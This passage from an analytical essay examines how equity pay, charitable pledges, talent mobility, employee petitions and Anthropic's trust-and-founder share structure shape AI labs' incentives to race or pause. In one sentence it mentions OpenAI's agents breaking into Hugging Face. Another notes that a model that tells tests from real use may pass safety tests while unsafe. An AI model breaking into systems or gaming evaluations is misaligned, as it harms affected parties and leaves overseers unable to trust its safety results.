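The company's other leaders and staff have also gained a lot. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received options in 2024 to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* gives the price per share as $5.61 in March 2025, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May. An employee's 100,000 shares would have risen in value from $561,000 in March 2025 to $8.3 million at the offer price. After the end of June 2026 the board granted staff another 91 million share units, then worth $5.8 billion.

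OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people, which Fore calls the highest of any technology start-up in history. Stock pay came to more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 40% of revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, shares made up about two-thirds of pay in 2025. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* calculates from the company's accounts that the 110 staff there averaged £791,000 in salary and about £1.5 million in shares.

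Sam Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. He has "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment, he said in an interview (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). His salary is about $76,000. His co-founder Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

Altman told a staff meeting in 2024 that investors were concerned that he had no shares (Fortune, 2024), and he now calls not having them a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". Investors want a chief executive to lose money when they do, although having no shares might look like an advantage in someone who has to decide whether to release a dangerous product. People who saw him forgo billions may also have wondered what he was after instead. When the interviewer suggested power, Altman said this "would be closer to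 true", and added that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

He also has indirect financial interests. Business Today (2026) reports that he owns stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI. He could gain if OpenAI grew and bought more from them, even if his OpenAI stake stayed close to zero.

OpenAI, whose chief executive has no shares, released Astra despite its testers' doubts, while Anthropic, whose chief executive has $20 billion at stake, delayed pretraining its next model. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a chief executive's shares were the main cause of racing. The two companies differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how strong the effect of shares is. But the comparison does suggest that having a chief executive without shares doesn't guarantee restraint, especially if his co-founder and staff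 hold many.

Little of this pay depends on safety. Financial Express reports that the share units Amodei received in 2025 vest over time, and only once the company's listing takes effect, which gave him a small extra reason to go public. Microsoft offers a related precedent. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. Cybersecurity is easier to check than the safety of an AI model, because a successful break-in leaves evidence and customers complain.

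### Whether a charitable pledge removes the incentive

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Each founder would still keep about $4 billion, and another billion would change their life very little.

A pledge to give away a fixed percentage weakens a founder's private incentive less than it seems to. If her shares rise by 10%, the part she keeps also rises by 10%. If she gets the same satisfaction from every 10% increase in her fortune, the pledge doesn't change how much she wants the price to rise. A promise to give away everything above $1 billion would remove her private gain from a higher price, as long as her shares stayed worth more than that.

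The other 80% gives her a different reason to want a high share price. A 1% rise adds about $1.1 billion to what the seven founders can give away. If $5,000 given to a good health charity saves a life, that is about 220,000 lives. Someone who has promised the money to the poor may feel obliged to earn another 1%, even though a selfish billionaire might be too rich to care about it.

If she counts lives consistently, she should also be very unwilling to risk a catastrophe for the sake of the donation. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people, so saving 220,000 lives justifies an added risk of only about 1 in 36,000. An honest altruist would refuse a faster release that raised the share price by 1% if she thought it added more risk than that. But nobody can measure a risk that small, while she can check the value of her donation every day. A founder who wants to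 race could easily persuade herself that the danger is smaller and that she is racing to help the poor.

Anthropic has tied more of its charitable giving to its valuation through a Public Benefit Fund, which received 5% of the company's shares. The board can give the fund another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. At that price, another 2% would be worth roughly $42 billion. If the shares stood at $120, a board deciding on a model release would know that a rise of about $4.50 could allow it to give that much away. Earnings targets create the same temptation to reach a threshold, because narrowly missing one can cost far more than the shortfall.

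Staff face a stronger version of the founders' incentive. *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that about half of them take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches their share donations. The company gives three shares for each one donated by a longer-serving employee, and one for each one donated by newer staff. When a longer-serving employee donates one share, each $1 rise in the share price adds $4 to the total gift.

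The recipients also come to depend on the share price. UA.News, citing TechCrunch interviews, expects much of the money to go to groups linked to AI safety research and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Some of the people best qualified to criticise a hasty release by Anthropic may therefore work for organisations funded by its shares. They might criticise it anyway, but a slowdown would reduce their funding.

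The non-profit OpenAI Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, like any other shareholder, until it sells its shares. It owned 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring and can receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02% of that sum.

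The pledges therefore mainly redirect the incentive. They remove it only to the extent that donors give the shares away soon, recipients sell them, and donors stop caring how much the gift is eventually worth. People who plan to give away most of their wealth may care more about others to begin with, which would be a reason to trust the founders' values even if the pledges did nothing to their incentives. Donors may also fail to follow through. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

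### Pay that would reward caution

A board that wanted less pressure to race could make people hold their shares for longer. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) compared companies whose shareholders narrowly approved proposals for longer-term executive pay with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. The companies that adopted such pay later performed better and invested more in innovation. Anthropic already has a rule with a similar effect. A founder who sells too many shares can lose their say over the founders' joint vote.

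Longer holding periods make people more patient, but patient people may also want to race. Someone who believes that AGI will be built within three years, and that the first company to build it will be worth almost everything, will race even if she can't sell her shares for ten. Executives can also get around a holding period by borrowing against their shares. According to Business Today, Altman has used shares in other start-ups as security for a bank credit line, so he could spend money without selling them.

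A clawback lets the company take pay back after something goes wrong. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover performance pay from executives if it was based on accounts that the company later had to correct. The rule doesn't cover shares that vest only with time, and it doesn't apply to safety failures. A board could write its own clawback that applies, for example, when executives release a model against the safety team's advice. That would discourage executives from overruling the team, but it would also encourage them to keep the team from putting its advice in writing. After the worst kind of failure, the company might also no longer exist to recover the money.

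Safety bonuses run into the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because they depend on what the company can measure. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, paid its executives a safety bonus for 2010, the year an explosion on the rig killed 11 people. The company told shareholders that its statistical safety record had been exemplary, based on how often accidents happened and how severe they could have been. After public criticism, the executives gave their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

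If an AI company paid bonuses for low numbers of reported incidents, staff might report fewer of the incidents that occur. If it paid for good results in safety tests, staff could train the model on similar tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use may pass even if it is unsafe in real use. An outside body could make cheating harder by choosing the tests and keeping them secret. The bonus would also have to be very large to matter to a founder. Even if Amodei counts only the fifth of his shares that he means to keep, a 1% change in the share price is worth $39 million to him, more than twice his total pay in 2025.

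Safety rewards are more likely to work for people with fewer shares. Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weaker incentives in the second. An AI company could pay the people who approve releases a high fixed salary and no shares, and keep shares for those who build and sell the models. To match what OpenAI's London staff earned in 2025, it would have to nearly triple their salaries. It would also have to stop reviewers from moving back into jobs with shares soon afterwards, because those who hope for such a job have a reason to please the people who could offer it.

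## Employees who can leave, and employees who want to slow down

Shares tie employees to a company only until a rival offers them something better. Unlike companies in most industries, a frontier AI company often can't replace an engineer who leaves, because few people have trained a very large model and they learned much of what they know by doing it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Only a small group of them has the experience to train and improve the best models, so a company's leaders have to consider how that group will react to a pause or a hasty release.

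### Why a departure can count twice

Suppose two AI companies each have 100 equally good researchers. If ten leave the first company and retire, it has ten fewer researchers than its rival. If they join the rival instead, it has 20 fewer. The rival also gains their knowledge, which economists call "learning by hiring". *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers who have it.

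The law does little to stop this in California, where most of the American companies do their research. Trade secret law forbids employees to take code or documents, but it doesn't cover general knowledge, skill and experience, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out. Employers elsewhere often use non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from working for a rival for months or years. California's courts refuse to enforce them, with narrow exceptions.

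The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on enforcing non-competes, which dates from 1872, helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Engineers in California carried know-how from firm to firm, and firms there learned faster as a result. Each employer would have liked to bind its own staff while hiring from others, so if the law had allowed it, all of them would probably have written non-competes and lost the benefit of the exchange. But by helping the industry move faster, the ban also makes it riskier for one company to slow down alone.

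In the earlier example, the company's leaders had a trust threshold of 33%. Suppose that some researchers want to work on the newest models and would leave if the company held back alone. If their departure lowers S from 1 to −1, the threshold rises to 50%. The company could also expect to gain researchers if it raced while its rival held back. If that raises T from 6 to 8, the threshold rises further, to 67%.

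| What researchers do when only one company restrains | R | T | P | S | Trust threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Some leave the company that restrains | 10 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 50% |
| They also join the company that races | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 | 67% |
| Some leave the company that races for the one that restrains | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0% |

In the last row, the researchers prefer the cautious company, and its leaders never do worse by holding back. Researchers' freedom to change employers can therefore make restraint much harder or much easier, depending on which company they want to work for.

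### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their researchers. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. For comparison, the median pay of chief executives at S&P companies was $17.1 million in 2024 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) cites a researcher who had accepted an offer and comments from a leaked company meeting, and concludes that the packages were worth many millions but nobody was really getting a $100 million signing bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that much of the pay was Meta stock that could take longer than the usual four years to vest. Recruits who left early could lose that stock, so the offers would also make it expensive to leave Meta.

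Meta hired at least 16 people, ten from OpenAI and the rest from companies including Google, Anthropic and Apple. One of the ten, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became Meta's chief scientist. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told his staff in a memo quoted by NDTV that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He assured them that the company was working around the clock to talk to people who had offers.

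Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Dario Amodei said doing so would be unfair to other staff and would "destroy" the company's culture (Fortune, 2025). He also said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Fortune, 2025). This is an employer's account of his own staff's loyalty, and employees who expected Anthropic to grow also had a financial reason to stay. Its shares rose almost fifteenfold between March 2025 and the listing, though nobody could be sure of that in 2025.

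Smaller companies had more trouble keeping people. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent* reports that Meta failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, which emphasises safety and had released no product, and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had launched one product when it lost a co-founder to Meta in 2025. Two more of its leaders left in January 2026, at least one of them for OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that at least two other researchers were leaving within days. These cases suggest that companies with few releases have difficulty keeping people, but the real reason may be that both companies were young and small.

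### Where researchers go

Zeki's figures for August 2026 show a lot of movement between direct rivals. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind now hires about two people in these jobs for each one who leaves, compared with about 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

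These ratios partly reflect growth, because a company that hires quickly has a high ratio even if many people leave. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If each company started the year with 100 people and grew at these rates, the ratios would mean that Anthropic lost about 7 of them and OpenAI about 21. This is a rough estimate because the growth rates cover a longer period than the ratios, but growth doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

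Older data show the same pattern. The venture investor SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, than to make the opposite move (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

Anthropic attracts researchers and has a reputation as the most cautious of these companies, so researchers clearly don't avoid a company just because it talks about safety. But current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan reasons people leave that should worry a company considering a pause: large cash offers, low morale, the appeal of OpenAI and Anthropic shares before a listing, and frustration with Google's place in the race. Some researchers also disliked tighter publication rules and being asked to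 build products. A company that paused alone might keep its reputation for caution and still lose people once it fell behind. Anthropic has been both cautious and near the front, so we can't tell from its record which of the two its staff would miss more.

Departures also tend to spread. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. The AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. A leader who expects to lose one researcher over a pause may therefore lose a team. Keeping and replacing people also takes a large staff. Human resources and recruiting account for 9.2% of employees at frontier AI companies, a higher share than at the big technology companies, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026).

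### Paying people to wait

DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some British staff to six-month non-competes and some senior researchers to year-long ones, while continuing to pay them.

During the waiting period, such a clause keeps a rival from gaining the researchers a company loses. In the example with 100 researchers at each company, the gap after ten departures would be 10 during that period instead of 20. By the time the ten started work at the rival, some of their knowledge would be out of date. If the clause halved the damage from losing staff, so that S fell to 0 instead of −1, the trust threshold would be 43% instead of 50%.

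Non-competes can also protect a reckless employer, because a researcher who objects to a hasty release can't immediately join a more careful company. They also haven't preserved DeepMind's lead in recruitment. Nolan reports that in 2022–23 the company made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but only 18.6% of them in 2025–26. Some people may hesitate to join an employer that they can't easily leave.

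### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most loudly had already switched to road transport.

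Hirschman also saw that leaving doesn't always help the person who leaves. A parent can take a child out of a bad school, but an official who resigns over a dangerous war still has to live with the war. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe is in the same position as the official. She may stay because she thinks she can do more good inside, but Hirschman warned that people can go on believing this for too long.

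Employees can use their power for purposes that have little to do with safety. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless their chief executive returned. The first prominent collective letter from employees about the dangers of AI came in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn". They wanted protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Whistle-blower laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and training a dangerous model was usually legal.

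### A petition that the employers supported

Two years later, far more people signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the list from the first day, with 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

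The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to pause, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

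Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The employees who signed were therefore hardly rebelling against their employers. Signing didn't require anyone to accept a smaller bonus or the loss of a lead, and even the purely financial investors in the earlier example prefer joint restraint to a joint race once the danger is large enough. The petition shows that many employees share that preference, but not whether they would want their own company to stop if its rival had stopped.

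The signatories were also a minority. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include people in sales or finance who may never have considered signing. thezvi observes that a much larger proportion of the best-known researchers signed, and their views probably matter more. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, perhaps because they feared the reaction of colleagues or future employers, though some may just have wanted privacy.

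Such letters can still make joint restraint easier, because staff at each company learn what staff at the other want. Earlier in 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI, because they believed the US government was playing the companies off against each other. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If OpenAI's leaders know that hundreds of Anthropic's employees want the option to slow down, they have a little more reason to expect Anthropic to keep to an agreement. In the example, this would raise p without changing anyone's payoffs.

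### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, signed the July petition and resigned six weeks later. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview. He still thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

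Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before the first of them would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. That makes his warning more credible than the same warning from someone about to sell shares, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

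In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish translation, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood it well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. If he is right, Anthropic's staff may prefer joint restraint and still race because they put p close to zero. He was more hopeful, and thought that events such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He asked other researchers to use the moment to demand different terms.

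Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him in public and stayed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. An employee who can say this and keep his job has unusual freedom to speak. Anthropic released a new model two weeks later, so it is less clear whether his words change the company's decisions.

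### Who remains when worried people leave

Hirschman's railway problem could arise in AI companies too. If the people who want restraint resign, those who remain will press for it less. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom want to slow down. If ten of the 30 leave and nobody replaces them, the share falls from 30% to 22%. It falls further if the company hires people who are happy to work at full speed.

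Like leaving the industry, moving to a more careful company can make joint restraint less likely. In the earlier example, cautious staff with a quarter of the weight lowered a company's trust threshold from 33% to 26%. Suppose two companies each have such staff, and each thinks its rival is 30% likely to hold back. Both hold back, because 30% is above their thresholds. If all the cautious staff move to one company and have half the weight there, its threshold falls to 20%, but the other's rises back to 33%, so only the first company still holds back.

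The petition offers some evidence on whether worried researchers have been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. A larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI, as we would expect if such moves had been happening for years, and Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees. But signing was also easier at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. And worried researchers have clearly not all left OpenAI, where the chief scientist, the chief research officer and the head of safety signed. In September the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling at full speed for much longer.

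High offers from rivals may instead draw away the employees who care least about safety, which would leave a staff that cares more about it on average. Amodei suggested in 2025 that Meta was not getting the people most committed to Anthropic's mission. But commitment to the mission can also mean wanting Anthropic to build the most powerful system first, so it doesn't guarantee support for a pause.

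### How shares buy silence, and what happens when they pay out

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents let it cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Vox, the news site that revealed the terms, also reported that the company could block former staff from selling their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the reports, Altman said OpenAI had never cancelled shares that anyone had already earned. The company removed the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

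An employer can keep people quiet without such a contract while much of their pay has yet to vest. A rising share price increases what they would lose by leaving, without any threat from the employer. A grant of Anthropic shares worth $400,000 in March 2025 was worth $5.9 million at the offer price. An employee with half of it still unvested would lose nearly $3 million by resigning, compared with $200,000 if the price had not moved. Speaking out can feel almost as expensive as resigning if she thinks she might lose her job for it.

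Employees who hold shares in a private company also have to wait for a buyer. AI companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which staff can sell some shares at a set price. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years at the company sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Former employees could take part, so people did not have to stay to sell. OpenAI was planning a tender offer in June 2026 at its $852 billion valuation, Mint reports. As long as a company decides when these sales happen and who may join them, anyone hoping to sell has a reason to avoid offending it.

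The first money an employee receives matters most. If an employee with $200,000 in savings receives $3 million, her wealth rises to $3.2 million, which is four doublings. Another $3 million would not quite double it again. If she values each doubling equally, she has about four times as much reason to wait for the first payment as for the second. Employees who expect sudden wealth therefore have a strong reason to stay until they can sell, and are much freer afterwards.

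Anthropic's staff are gaining that freedom in stages, as the restrictions on selling shares after the listing expire. Some may use it to resign over safety, as Coxon did without waiting. Others will start companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, spreading the industry's resources over more firms makes the race more dangerous, so researchers who become rich enough to be independent could also speed it up.

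### Which way staff push overall

A confidential survey could ask employees whether their own company should stop training if inspectors confirmed that a rival had stopped, a question that was not in the July petition. The answers would show whether employees' preferences fit an assurance game, in which they would stop if the rival did, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would keep training anyway. The survey would be more useful if researchers could separate the answers of people who train new models from everyone else's, since ten experienced pretraining researchers can probably delay a model more by resigning than a hundred salespeople can.

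Employees' behaviour would be better evidence than their survey answers, which commit them to nothing. Companies could record where people go in the months after a pause and after a disputed release, such as Astra. If staff respond to a pause by leaving for a company that is still training, they are pushing towards racing, and if they respond to a hasty release by leaving for a more careful rival, they are pushing towards restraint. Pay is another measure. If a company that had committed to pausing under certain conditions could hire equally good researchers for less than its competitors, its staff would in effect be funding part of the restraint by accepting lower pay.

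Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run from November to January is a poor test of whether its employees approve of slowing down. Most of them can't yet sell most of their shares, so even if few leave this winter, that would be weak evidence that they approve. A pause after those restrictions expire would be a better test, provided that Anthropic compared the people who left with those who had sold their shares and stayed.

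## Founders and the legal control of AI companies

Suppose an AI company's investors and most of its staff, who own shares, want it to release a model next week, but the chief executive wants three more months of testing. The law leaves that choice to the directors, so she needs their support, and she can keep it only if the people who elect the directors don't replace them. At Anthropic, those people are mainly the trustees of a trust and seven founders who share a single, very powerful vote.

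### What directors may choose

Delaware law governs many large American companies, wherever they have their offices. It requires directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company and its shareholders before themselves (the duty of loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

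Even an ordinary company has a lot of room for restraint. If its directors delay a model because a dangerous release could bring lawsuits or drive away customers, a judge will not ask whether a shorter delay would have been enough. But directors risk losing in court if they admit to putting something else above shareholders' interests. Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified advertising website Craigslist, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, did this when they adopted a takeover defence to protect the site's culture of community service. They held most of the shares, but eBay, a minority shareholder, sued, and in 2010 a Delaware judge struck the defence down. So founders are not entitled to put safety openly above profit just because they hold a majority of the votes.

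Directors of a public benefit corporation can tell shareholders that a pause will cost them money and choose it anyway. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit, which at Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The law protects the directors' decision if they are informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not normally make a director an interested party.

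Directors have the same freedom to race. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that the people a company affects cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, so a wealthy critic of a hasty release could buy enough to sue. She would probably lose, because the directors could answer that they had weighed the danger and judged the benefits greater. The chapter adds that the public benefit form may be nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary corporations when they consider other people's interests.

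A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has required only board approval and a simple majority of shareholder votes to do this, unless the company's charter requires more. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024.

### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

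| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Only where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

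Anthropic has only one Class F share. Libnanews reports that its weight adjusts at each vote so that the founders keep 50.1% of the general votes, however many new shares the company issues. A bidder like the one in Hart and Zingales's example, who bought a clean company to make it dirty, could buy every Class A share in Anthropic and still have only 49.9%.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share of the vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore decide, and that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote. The founders may vote their own Class A shares as they like. Those shares gave each founder another 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express, so all seven acting together have about 61%.

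Dario Amodei can't control the company with his one vote in seven. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 70% of the Class A votes favour it, so will 70% of the founders' 50.1%, and it passes. The prospectus's warning that buyers cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote" therefore holds only while most founders agree.

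As founders leave, control becomes more concentrated among those who remain. With three left, two of them could direct the 50.1% of votes. To count as eligible, a founder must also keep a minimum number of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The remaining one or two founders could therefore keep the share for almost 18 months.

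Class A shareholders would then decide general matters, but they still couldn't quickly replace the board. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the directors would serve three-year terms in three groups, with only one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers.

### The trust that elects most of the board

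The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills most seats on the board through its Class T share, although one of those seats needs additional approval, as Sharma notes. The founders' 50.1% does not cover these seats. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trust could choose only one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust's share of the board was to grow in stages.

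The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive or set the company's strategy, but the directors they elect can do both. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, Askell's co-author, who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen. Judging by the trust's written powers, she seems right, especially now that it can elect a majority of the board.

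The trustees may be reluctant to use that power. According to *Amoral Drift*, they elect one another for one-year terms, and two had left without replacement by early 2025. The chapter cites research on foundation-owned companies, which tend to do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners. A trustee with a one-year term, no shares and no part in running the company may find it hard to feel that way.

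Sharma reports that an outside shareholder who thinks the trustees are neglecting their duties can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if she, or a group she belongs to, has held at least 10% of the voting power for a year and keeps it throughout the case. The Class F share and the trustees' own shares don't count towards the total. Anthropic has about 7.5 billion Class A shares, judging by the founders' percentages, so 10% cost about $73 billion at the first day's closing price. Amazon's and Google's large stakes would presumably not qualify, because their shares carry no general votes. To enforce the directors' balancing duty, a shareholder would need a stake worth only $2 million.

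The company, the voting trustees and Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement, but nobody can enforce it on behalf of the public. *Amoral Drift* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it make money in a dangerous way.

### Whether founders and staff can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could restrain the founders only when enough employees supported it.

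Published accounts of the charter are consistent with Mowshowitz's claim but don't confirm it. Business Standard, relaying a report in *The Information*, describes the employees' special shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Libnanews reports that the rules on the trust's share have their own conditions for amendment. Neither specifies which votes would be enough to change the trust's powers, so the claim rests on his reading.

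Before the listing, Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust against its wishes. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the earlier charter, under which 85% of the general votes, not counting the trust's own, were enough. Shareholders could also do it with separate majorities of founders and investors. Fortune (2026) reports that the legal scholar Jesse Fried saw such a power as an advantage over OpenAI's structure because it let investors remove guardians who performed badly. But the risk of removal may also deter guardians from making unpopular decisions.

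Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for releasing a dangerous model. If the founders needed employees' votes to reverse the dismissal, the result would depend on how employees felt about him, and most OpenAI employees sided with their chief executive in 2023. If the founders had no power to reverse it, they could still resign and take many of the staff with them. The trust is therefore more likely to prevail when the founders and staff are divided than when they are united.

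The trust and the founders are also connected in another way. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee.

### Who decides on a release

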